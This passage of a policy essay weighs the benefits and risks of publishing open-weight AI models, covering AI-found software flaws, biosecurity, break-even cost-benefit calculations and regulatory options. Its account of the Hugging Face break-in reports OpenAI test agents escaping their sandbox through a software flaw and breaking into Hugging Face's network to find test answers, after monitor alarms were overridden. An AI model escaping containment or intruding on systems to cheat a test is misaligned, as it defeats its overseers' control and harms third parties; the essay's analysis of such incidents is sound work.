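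The second number depends heavily on what attackers want. The groups that Anthropic caught hacking were mostly after money, secrets or political embarrassment, and most of those aims require the victim's systems to keep working. At one energy company, ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Extortionists gain more from making that threat than from carrying it out, but a government at war might carry it out.

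Failed attempts at mass harm would be much better evidence of the risk of catastrophe than any number of successful thefts, because they would show that someone had both the intention and part of the means. Among the hacking cases with named investigators, the Taiwan attack came closest to such an attempt, when the agents moved on to the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies. But the reports describe a search for ways in and do not establish whether the attackers wanted to damage anything.

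## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. Which side gains more depends on the field. A software company can use a new model to search its own program for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks, but someone whose photographs are online has no comparable defence against a person misusing them with an image generator.

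### What tips the balance

An attacker can have the advantage even when the defender has the same model, because the defender has to find every flaw and the attacker needs only one. Suppose a company's program has 20 hidden flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in, and each search with a new model has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. The company and a criminal each search once, and the company fixes everything it finds. For each flaw, there is a 25% chance that the company misses it and the criminal finds it, so the criminal has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of finding at least one flaw that the company hasn't fixed.

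A head start can reverse this. If the company completes five searches and installs the fixes before the criminal begins, the criminal's chance falls to 27%. If the company completes ten, it falls to about 1%.

The example is too optimistic for the company because it assumes that every fix works and reaches every customer at once. If customers take three months to install a fix, the criminal has three more months to use the flaw. The example is also too pessimistic for the company because it assumes that the searches are independent. A real model may miss the same flaws every time, and a criminal with the same model would miss them too.

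Layered defences also help because an attacker has to succeed more than once. When Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack recent versions of Firefox, one of Mozilla's published fixes revealed a flaw, but the model also needed a second, unpublished one to get past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

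The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a defender using an open model because closed models would not do the work. The attack began inside OpenAI, which was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers' requests, to see the most the models could do, and had confined the models to a test environment without direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026).

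According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents running on these models got out on 8 July through an unknown flaw in a piece of supporting software. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login details left exposed online to break into parts of its production network. They took some internal data and four private collections of code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. The agents were trying to cheat on the test and apparently did not aim to cause damage.

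Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the records to closed models to find out what the agents had touched, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini. The team then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, running it on the company's own machines so the data stayed in-house. It took the team hours rather than days to reconstruct the timeline, identify the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

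This is good evidence of a practical benefit. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but OpenAI's does not, and OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already using them to reconstruct the attack when the two teams made contact. It is less clear how much the newest open model mattered. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only three weeks before the attack, and Hugging Face did not report trying an older model. Reading a log is easier than planning an intrusion, so an older model might have been enough. Hugging Face also has the hardware to run a model with 753 billion weights, which few small companies have.

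The incident is also strong evidence against assuming that a model is safe because its weights are secret. A ban on open weights would not have prevented this attack, and OpenAI missed several chances to stop it. In May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the supporting software, and it shut that copy down. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents escaped the next day.

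OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then that its own models were the attackers.

Critics of open release can fairly answer that these models were running without the safeguards and monitoring applied to customers' use. They can also point out that OpenAI was still able to withdraw the research model afterwards, by deactivating and encrypting the weights and cutting off its researchers' access. If the model had been public, thousands of people could have kept running it. Keeping it private therefore made another attack easier to prevent, although it had not prevented the first.

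### Whether vetted access would have served as well

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give vetted security teams models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. The security company PromptArmor doubts that such programmes would necessarily have solved the problem, because they often cover only some of a provider's models. Still, if Hugging Face had joined one before the attack, it could probably have found a closed model that could read the log and wouldn't refuse to.

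It would have had to send the log, including working credentials, to another company. Staff could have cancelled or masked the credentials first, but that would have taken time during an emergency. They also did not yet know who was behind the attack, and if they had chosen OpenAI's programme, they would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had broken in.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A gated model would have given Hugging Face nearly the same freedom if the company had downloaded it before the attack, and any vetting scheme would surely have accepted such a prominent company. Gating would be a bigger problem for a ten-person firm that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night, because it may never have applied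 for access.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, concluded from the refusals that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. He was right that the safeguards had hampered a defender, but they also block attackers' requests, so that doesn't justify removing them. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

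### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding flaws before a break-in could help far more people than reading a log after one, and Z.ai made this its main argument for GLM-5.3. It wrote, according to Axios, that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces", and it called for an "open shield". On the day of the announcement, 14 August, its public ledger, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws critical or high in severity.

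GLM-5.3 did not find all of these by itself. Z.ai credits its GLM models in general, and the technology company noze points out in *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) that the ledger also names the teams who submitted the findings. One security firm, Clouditera, submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325. The ledger is good evidence that people working with AI can find many flaws, but it gives little indication of how much the model adds to their work.

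The ledger's overview does not include the number of flaws fixed by maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after open-source projects. Z.ai had made 53 of the findings public by 14 August and was withholding details of the other 2,383. Maintainers may already have fixed some of the withheld flaws, so 53 is not a count of repairs.

Two similar programmes do count repairs. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had released fixes for 629 (12%). The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 reports to 70 projects, and 466 of them (23%) have led to a fix in the project's code. If maintainers fixed Z.ai's findings at the same rates, they would repair between 300 and 560, leaving about 1,900 or more open. The percentages should rise with time because many reports are recent. Some reports are also false alarms that need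 no fix.

The main limit on defenders is the number of people available to review and fix flaws. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, judging 94% of those to be real. Someone then has to write each fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and Anthropic notes that even a released fix may not be widely installed. AI has greatly sped up the search for flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders, but has done much less to speed up the repairs that only defenders need.

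Attackers also face a bottleneck, because they must turn a flaw into a working attack, but AI models are quickly getting better at this. In Z.ai's tests on ExploitGym, a set of 869 such tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 29 within two hours and GLM-5.3, released about two months later, solved 105, according to Z.ai's model card. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216. Volunteer projects could hardly have more than tripled their capacity for repairs in those two months.

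A fix can help attackers before it protects anyone, as the Firefox attacks showed. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may still be too slow. The attacks on Chrome failed even though the researchers spent about as much on them as on Firefox, around $100,000, so the result does not extend to every well-defended program. The researchers declined to judge the overall balance between attack and defence.

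Much of the defensive work does not require published weights. Anthropic searched its 680 projects with closed models. Z.ai's programme for maintainers offers to scan their code, which it could do just as well without publishing the weights. Z.ai argues, Baptista and Chen report, that small security teams should not have to depend on a few closed providers. That is a fair point for teams that no provider has approved and for companies that cannot let their code leave their own systems. Open release most helps these defenders and the attackers whom a closed provider would have refused, exposed or banned.

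Nobody has measured how much wide access helps attackers or defenders. With a model as strong as GLM-5.3, attackers probably benefit more in the first months, because they can use it immediately while most repairs wait in a queue. Defenders may benefit more later if they work through the queue before a stronger model adds to it.

### Why biology is different

A software company can send a fix to 200 million computers within days, but a vaccine maker has to test its product on volunteers, manufacture hundreds of millions of doses and get them administered. For this reason, Amodei worried in his July post for Anthropic that biology would strongly favour attackers. He considered even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines, a task of several years.

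Early access to a model also helps biological defenders less than software defenders. A software company already has the program it needs to search for flaws, but a vaccine maker usually needs to know which virus to prepare for, and the attacker chooses the virus. A single successful attack may cause a catastrophe, because a contagious virus spreads without further effort from the person who released it. Network defenders also learn from frequent small attacks, whereas biological defenders might face the worst engineered epidemic first.

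Amodei presented this as a worry that testing should settle. Slow defence matters only if someone can carry out the attack, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear sign that models helped novices complete the work. His example also concerns defence after a virus is spreading, but some defences work earlier and do not depend on predicting which virus an attacker will use. If every company that makes DNA to order checked its customers and their requests, the materials for many different viruses would be harder to obtain, and governments could probably require such checks much sooner than anyone could vaccinate a population.

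The case for caution is much stronger in biology than in hacking. If an open model helped a virologist and a would-be attacker equally, the attacker would have the advantage, because the virologist's work would take years to protect anyone.

### The comparison with open-source software

The July letter's signatories compared open models with open-source software. Openness works for software largely because the person endangered by a flaw is also the person who installs the fix. A hospital with a faulty web server wants the corrected version, and once the hospital installs it, intruders can no longer use that flaw.

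Some faults in AI models are like this. If a model invents drug doses, the clinics that use it will want a better version, and outsiders who can examine the weights may help to explain the error. Such faults are still harder to repair than those in ordinary software. A programmer can read the code and correct the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so the developer usually has to train the model further. Derivative models also do not receive the correction automatically. If Alibaba repaired a fault in Qwen, the makers of more than 150,000 derivatives would each have to decide whether to rebuild theirs.

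The comparison fails for misuse. A model that will help with an attack endangers people other than its user, and an attacker who has a copy does not want that fixed. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 after it published the weights. Defenders can fix Firefox but not the copy of GLM-5.3 that someone is using to attack it, so they have to fix every program the model can break into, one at a time.

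Open-source software's record is also less reassuring than the letter implies. The flaws in Z.ai's ledger had existed for an average of 26.6 years before anyone found them, and the oldest dated from 1981. The average exaggerates how long flaws usually last, since it leaves out those that people had already found and fixed. But the ledger shows that thousands of serious mistakes can survive for decades in code that anyone may read. Because the code is public, an attacker could find them just as Z.ai's partners did.

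But keeping code secret is becoming a weaker defence. Ament and colleagues note that AI is getting better at turning a finished program back into readable code, and that Anthropic's Mythos has already done this with Windows. Makers of closed software will therefore face the same race to deliver fixes.

### Using the months before open models catch up

Because open models trail the best closed ones by some months, defenders with early access to the closed models can search for flaws first. In the example of the 20 flaws, the company makes its ten searches during this lag. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies similar reasoning to loss of control. It argues that if closed AI systems are trustworthy, they will have about six months to warn of a dangerous open model and prepare for it. The essay considers deliberate misuse by people a harder problem.

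The lag is useful only if defenders finish the work before it ends, and judging by the repair figures, they probably don't. On 2 November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix. Maintainers had released 629 fixes for flaws found over the previous year, an average of about 52 a month. At that pace, the rest would take seven years to fix. The pace is presumably higher now because the programme has grown, but even at ten times the average, the backlog would last more than eight months, which is longer than AISI's estimate of the lag for hacking.

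More early access to models would not clear this backlog. Maintainers need money and staff to check reports and write fixes, and must deal with the most dangerous flaws first. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep a fix private until they are ready to deliver it, and to avoid publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws. Hospitals and companies then have to install the updates. Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked over a weekend, changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

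A developer can delay releasing a model's weights to give maintainers more time to fix the flaws the model has found. Z.ai's two-week wait before publishing GLM-5.3 was far too short for volunteers to fix more than 2,000 flaws. A longer wait would have helped only until another developer published a model of similar ability.

In biology, a lag of a few months might be long enough to tighten the checks on DNA orders, but not to develop a vaccine and give it to most of the world.

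## Weighing ordinary benefits against a rare catastrophe

Users of a strong open model benefit every year, and economists can at least roughly estimate by how much. The catastrophe that critics fear is unlikely in any given year, but it could do many thousands of times more harm than a year's benefits are worth. One can compare the two by multiplying that harm by the catastrophe's probability and weighing the result against the benefits that a restriction would eliminate.

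### The break-even probability

A restriction covers only some open models, and many of their users can switch to something nearly as good. The yearly loss is therefore much smaller than the total value of open models:

*Benefit lost = total yearly benefit × share from affected models × share with no substitute*

The last share is the part of the value that users still lose after switching to their best alternative. The harm on the other side has two factors:

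*Harm avoided = yearly probability of catastrophe that the restriction removes × cost of the catastrophe*

The break-even probability is the added chance of catastrophe at which a release's expected harm equals its expected benefit. It is calculated by dividing the benefit lost by restricting the release by the harm the catastrophe would cause.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose open models are worth $20 billion a year to their users. This is far more than the direct savings Nagle and Yue estimated for 2025, to allow for later growth and for uses that depend on having the weights. Suppose also that 10% of this value comes from models that a restriction would cover, and that half of that has no substitute. Users would then lose $1 billion a year. A catastrophe that killed 10 million people, at $10 million per life, would cost $100 trillion. The restriction therefore prevents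 more expected harm than it costs if it lowers the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000 ($1 billion divided by $100 trillion).

Using the whole $20 billion in the calculation would raise the acceptable risk 20-fold, to 1 in 5,000. Defenders of open release make this mistake when they cite the total use of open models to argue against a rule that covers only the most capable ones.

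The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made a similar calculation about bioterrorism, according to Reason magazine. He put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1,000 trillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which would break even if the yearly probability of an attack were 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true probability was much higher. His break-even figure is correct only if the research would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the break-even probability would be 1 in 50,000. The calculation for a limit on open weights needs the same correction, because attackers could still trick closed models or use models published before the limit.

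The benefits and expected losses must also cover the same period. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) argues that the yearly cost of moving people away from a coast at risk of tsunamis has to be compared with the yearly expected loss, not the total. An AI model's benefits and risks may last for different lengths of time. Suppose users gain $1 billion a year from a model for two years, until something better replaces it, but attackers find it useful for four. The release then brings $2 billion in benefits and four years of risk, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 200,000 a year.

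### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input of the example at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Break-even | High value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total yearly benefit | $2 billion | 1 in 1 million | $200 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share from affected models | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share with no substitute | 5% | 1 in 1 million | 100% | 1 in 50,000 |
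| Cost of the catastrophe | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | 1 in 1 million |

The formula only multiplies and divides, so a tenfold change in any input changes the result tenfold, and the most uncertain inputs matter most. Neither share can exceed 100%, so correcting the share with no substitute can at most double the break-even probability. The share from affected models is harder to estimate, because models with more than 100 billion weights account for 1% of downloads but probably much more of hosted use. The cost of a catastrophe could be a thousand times higher in some scenarios than in others.

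The most uncertain number is the probability of catastrophe that a release adds, which has to be compared with the break-even probability. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made one of the most careful attempts to estimate such a probability. He considered attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack would spread. He then asked what would happen if AI systems enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers with planning.

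In that scenario, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion. But his 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%.

The $100 billion is the effect of AI in general, without further safeguards. If publishing weights accounted for 1% of it, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, equal to the benefit lost in the example. If one wrongly counted the full $20 billion as lost, publication would have to account for 20% for the harm to equal the benefit. Open release of a model that really had these abilities would therefore be hard to justify by its ordinary benefits. The estimate gives no reason to restrict a model that lacks them, and in the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with language models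 did not clearly do better than those without.

### When a release also lowers the risk

The added probability is a net figure, because a published model can prevent some catastrophes as well as cause them. Suppose attackers using a model add 3 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, while defenders and safety researchers using it subtract 2 in 100,000. The net increase is 1 in 100,000, which is the break-even point in the example. A study that counted only misuse would find an increase three times as large as the net figure.

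*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid. The author values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. The author still thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the weights to reduce the risk of AI systems taking control and the public would become more aware of what AI can do.

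The conclusion depends on how large that second risk is. The author expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people in expectation. If publication reduced that toll by one part in 16,000, it would save as many people as AI-assisted bioterrorism would kill in a year. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. The author acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful. If this raised the larger risk by one part in 16,000, the expected deaths from publication would double. The author therefore calls the benefit "pretty uncertain" and does not campaign for such releases.

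One reader of the essay objected that safety researchers had rarely used the full weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with small ones. If that is still true, limiting large models would hinder little safety research. The author also thinks that closed developers could reduce the benefit of releasing weights by giving safety researchers better access. The author thinks release would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

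### If another developer would publish anyway

Withholding a model achieves less if someone else is about to publish one just as good. Suppose a company holds back its model for a year, but a rival publishes an equal one after three months. Users lose three months of benefit, or $250 million in the example, and the world avoids three months of added risk. The lost benefit and the avoided risk are both three-quarters smaller, so the break-even probability stays at 1 in 100,000 a year, but the decision matters much less.

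The harm avoided and the benefit lost may not shrink equally, however. If the rival is Chinese and American law keeps hospitals and companies from using its model, they will lose the benefit for the whole year while attackers ignore the law. Suppose the rival's release reduces the harm avoided by 90% but the benefit lost by only half. The break-even probability then rises to 1 in 20,000, which makes the restriction harder to justify.

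*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. Every group needs time to find a substitute for a withheld model, whether by stealing weights, copying a closed model's answers or waiting for a foreign release. In Commey's illustrative baseline, this takes well-resourced attackers 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, an attacker has a 61% chance of having found a substitute, compared with 50% for a defender. Immediate publication would therefore help defenders slightly more than attackers, if both groups could make equally good use of the model.

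But publication would also help opportunists who would never go to such trouble to find a substitute, and they would gain nearly the full ability of the model. Attackers might also get more out of the model than defenders do. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so publication adds more to their abilities than to the defenders'.

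If every developer expects another to release a model, each can call its own release harmless while the small added risks accumulate. To prevent this, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before comparing releases. If the leading developers agreed to hold back, each could expect its restraint to delay the harm longer, but users would also wait longer for the benefits.

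### The value of waiting

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once released. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this kind of choice in environmental policy in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A landowner who preserves a forest can still clear it next year, but cannot undo the clearing. If the landowner may soon learn how valuable the forest is, preserving it for now has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines this value as the expected gain from waiting, compared with the better of the two immediate choices.

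The same reasoning applies to a new model. Suppose it will be worth $1 billion a year to its users for two years, and there is a 1% chance that it has a dangerous ability. If it does, publishing it creates a 0.15% chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected benefit is $2 billion and the expected harm is $1.5 billion, so the simple comparison favours publication by $0.5 billion. Now suppose the developer can test the model for three months first, which costs users $0.25 billion, and will publish only if it passes. For simplicity, assume the test never fails a harmless model.

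| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Never publish | $0 |
| Publish now | $0.5 billion |
| Wait, with a test that finds every dangerous model | $1.73 billion |
| Wait, with a test that finds half of them | $0.99 billion |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | $0.25 billion |

With the perfect test, waiting is worth $1.23 billion more than publishing at once. Even a poor test justifies the delay if it would catch at least 17% of dangerous models. If nobody learns anything during the delay, it costs users $0.25 billion and brings no benefit.

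Arrow and Fisher's argument is therefore a strong case for testing before publication, but not for an indefinite delay. The case is weaker if a rival publishes an equally capable model during the test. Waiting may also cause permanent losses. The OECD points out that a government that delays climate policy to learn more may allow irreversible warming. Similarly, if a patient dies because a hospital received a better diagnostic model too late, that loss is irreversible. The OECD also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than valuing the forests correctly, so considering the value of waiting does not replace good estimates of benefit and harm.

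Waiting for evidence can mean delaying restrictions or delaying publication. NTIA advised gathering evidence before restricting anything, which left developers free to publish in the meantime. A government that follows this advice keeps its choice about future models but loses it for each model published while it studies the problem. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delaying publication, because nobody can undo it. NTIA could answer that restrictions are also hard to undo, since companies and researchers that leave the field may not return. A three-month delay for testing is unlikely to drive many of them away, but a ban lasting years might.

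### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

People on both sides of the debate use the standard method of cost-benefit analysis, which is to multiply probabilities by costs. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing more to prevent global catastrophes, even without counting the interests of distant generations. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar McGinnis, who draws the opposite conclusion about AI. He argues that there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating it for existential risk, because regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits. The two arguments differ in the probabilities, costs and benefits they assume, which the method cannot determine.

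*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner concerned with everyone's welfare should accept transformative AI only if the one-off chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is that high, even for extinction, because refusing the AI would mean giving up all the economic growth it could bring. A single open release offers only a tiny part of that growth, so it could justify only a risk far below 0.28%.

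Expected value also treats a certain loss of $1 billion and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 trillion as equally bad, though many people would consider the second worse. Households usually pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss because they could not recover from losing the house. A society that feels the same way about catastrophes should restrict a release even when the added risk is somewhat below the break-even point.

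Supporters of precaution argue that governments may act against a grave threat before anyone can establish its probability. But this principle sets no limit on how much to sacrifice, and it can recommend opposite policies when restrictions also have dangers, such as leaving defenders without tools. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes a more modest version, which it attributes to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which regulators facing a catastrophic risk first decide what they want to achieve and then choose the cheapest way to do it.

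The least disruptive way to reduce the risk of engineered epidemics may not involve restricting open-weight models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required frontier models to be closed and well protected, and required companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. This drop is the combined effect of these measures, so it cannot be credited to closed weights alone. If checks on DNA orders would achieve most of the reduction, a government could get most of the protection while leaving open models unrestricted.

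Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object more fundamentally to using such numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like human extinction through AI has ever happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them put it at 12% or more. Among people with strong forecasting records, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave answers close to zero.

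A good track record does not show which forecasters to trust about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. They add that a democratic government must justify limits on people's freedom with reasons the public can examine. They give restrictions on open models as an example, because some people would have to make a real sacrifice to prevent a speculative danger.

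Their objection is strongest for extinction and weaker for an epidemic or a large computer attack. Righetti could at least use data on how many people have the relevant training and on past attacks. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his report gave similar median estimates, with the yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, but they could see his figures, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Even on a subject they knew well, most of the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were wrong. They expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

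Adding detail to a model doesn't remove the guesswork either. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of inputs. Keeping the AI model under the developer's control was best in 18.3% of them, and publishing it with its safeguards in place was best in 43.6%. Developer control was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range of inputs and in 32.3% with a wider one. The percentages depend on the ranges chosen, and Commey warns against reading them as probabilities.

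The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that even a government that refuses to estimate the risk has to permit the release or stop it. If stopping it would cost users $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a government that permits the release acts as if the added risk were below 1 in 100,000, and one that stops it acts as if the risk were higher. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if the probabilities are so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

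Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit others' freedom, and they prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. That is a reasonable political principle, and checks on DNA orders probably meet it. But it is a choice about who should bear the harm from a mistake, and it doesn't change how likely the catastrophe is.

The break-even probability is useful even when nobody trusts a single estimate, as long as the estimates all fall on the same side of it. For the 12-billion-weight model on a notebook computer in Mainz, even pessimists would probably put the added risk far below any plausible break-even. At the other extreme, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish a model that can create weapons of mass destruction, and agreeing with that hardly requires an exact probability. Between the two are models such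 as GLM-5.3, for which reasonable estimates may fall on both sides. When they do, the calculation can't settle the choice, which then depends on who has the burden of proof and how much the developer could learn by waiting.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

An expected-value calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In the example, the $1 billion benefit comes to 12.5 cents a year for each of the world's 8 billion people. At the break-even probability, each person also faces a 1 in 80 million chance every year of dying in the catastrophe. Many people might accept that exchange. But if the whole $1 billion goes to 10 million users, each of them gains $100, while the other 99.9% of humanity take the same risk for no benefit. The totals are identical, but the second case is much harder to defend. The users could in theory compensate everyone else, but nobody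 has proposed this, and payment could not compensate the people who died.

Developers have even less reason to count the full harm, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion expects a release to raise its profits by $100 million a year. If a catastrophe would bankrupt it, the release is profitable at any yearly probability of catastrophe below 1 in 500, which is 200 times the break-even probability for society as a whole. Commey notes that companies also err in the other direction. A company that keeps its model closed collects the subscriptions, while the defenders who could have used the weights bear the loss, so it may restrict access more than is good for society.

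The burdens of a restriction are also uneven. Everyone would be slightly safer, but the hospital that cannot send out its records and the team retraining a model for a neglected language would bear most of the burden. Bengio and colleagues warn that communities in poorer regions may miss out on AI altogether without open weights. A government could reduce this unfairness by funding secure access to the restricted models for such hospitals and language teams. People who bear the risk of a release have no equally simple remedy, since they live in every country and mostly have no say in the decision.

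Tse and colleagues expect decision-makers to reach different conclusions about the same model because some tolerate more risk than others, so it matters who decides. Even the author who thinks publishing dangerous models might save lives overall considers it a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to do so on its own, but would accept the decision from an impartial body, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly. An assembly in one country would still represent only a small part of the people at risk.

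## Rules between a ban and unrestricted release

Governments and developers can limit the danger of open weights without banning them. Six kinds of rule are under discussion or already in use. The table assumes that one country adopts each rule alone.

| Rule | Uses it would stop | Risk it would reduce | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barring domestic firms from Chinese models | Lawful use of those models at home | Hidden backdoors, dependence on a foreign supplier | Renamed derivatives |
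| Export controls | New open releases, if they cover weights; none directly, if they cover chips | Spread of new weights, foreign progress | Smuggled chips, foreign releases |
| Mandatory tests above a threshold | Models that fail, or whose makers cannot afford the test | Release of a model known to be dangerous | Further training after the test |
| Staged release | Private use during the wait | Attacks before defenders are ready | A rival's release |
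| Removing dangerous training material | Some security and biology work | Misuse by people who cannot retrain a model | Supplying the missing information |
| Halting frontier development | Improvements beyond the limit | Dangers of models nobody has built yet | Further training of published models |

### Barring firms from Chinese models

The China FIREWALL Act and the clause in the Senate's defence bill apply to government bodies. If Congress extended the bar to every American company, a firm that runs Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro might move to Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. On 3 December 2026, Ergo was 84 days further behind the best closed models than Kimi was, so the firm would lose that much progress and would also have to test and adapt its software. Many firms would face this choice. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories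 the global default for developers who want a model they can download and modify.

Like the two bills, a wider bar would protect against hidden backdoors and foreign pressure but do little against misuse. A firm could get round the bar, knowingly or not, by using a Chinese model that someone had fine-tuned and renamed. Tse and colleagues describe ways to identify which model a derivative came from and to watermark weights so that copies stay recognisable, but someone willing to make an effort can defeat both.

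Congress is also considering a gentler approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which usually means legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. If these policies produced better American models, a later bar would also do less harm, because the firm in the example could switch to something better than Ergo.

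### Export controls

Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that an export control took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June because it required a licence before any foreign person could use them, and Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality in real time.

The same requirement would amount to a ban if it applied to published weights, because a file that anyone can download is available to every foreigner. If Google had needed a licence for each foreign recipient of Gemma 2, AI Singapore might not have been able to build SEA-LION on it. American users would lose the model too, unless Google set up a domestic download service that checked nationality, and even then a single leak could make the weights available abroad.

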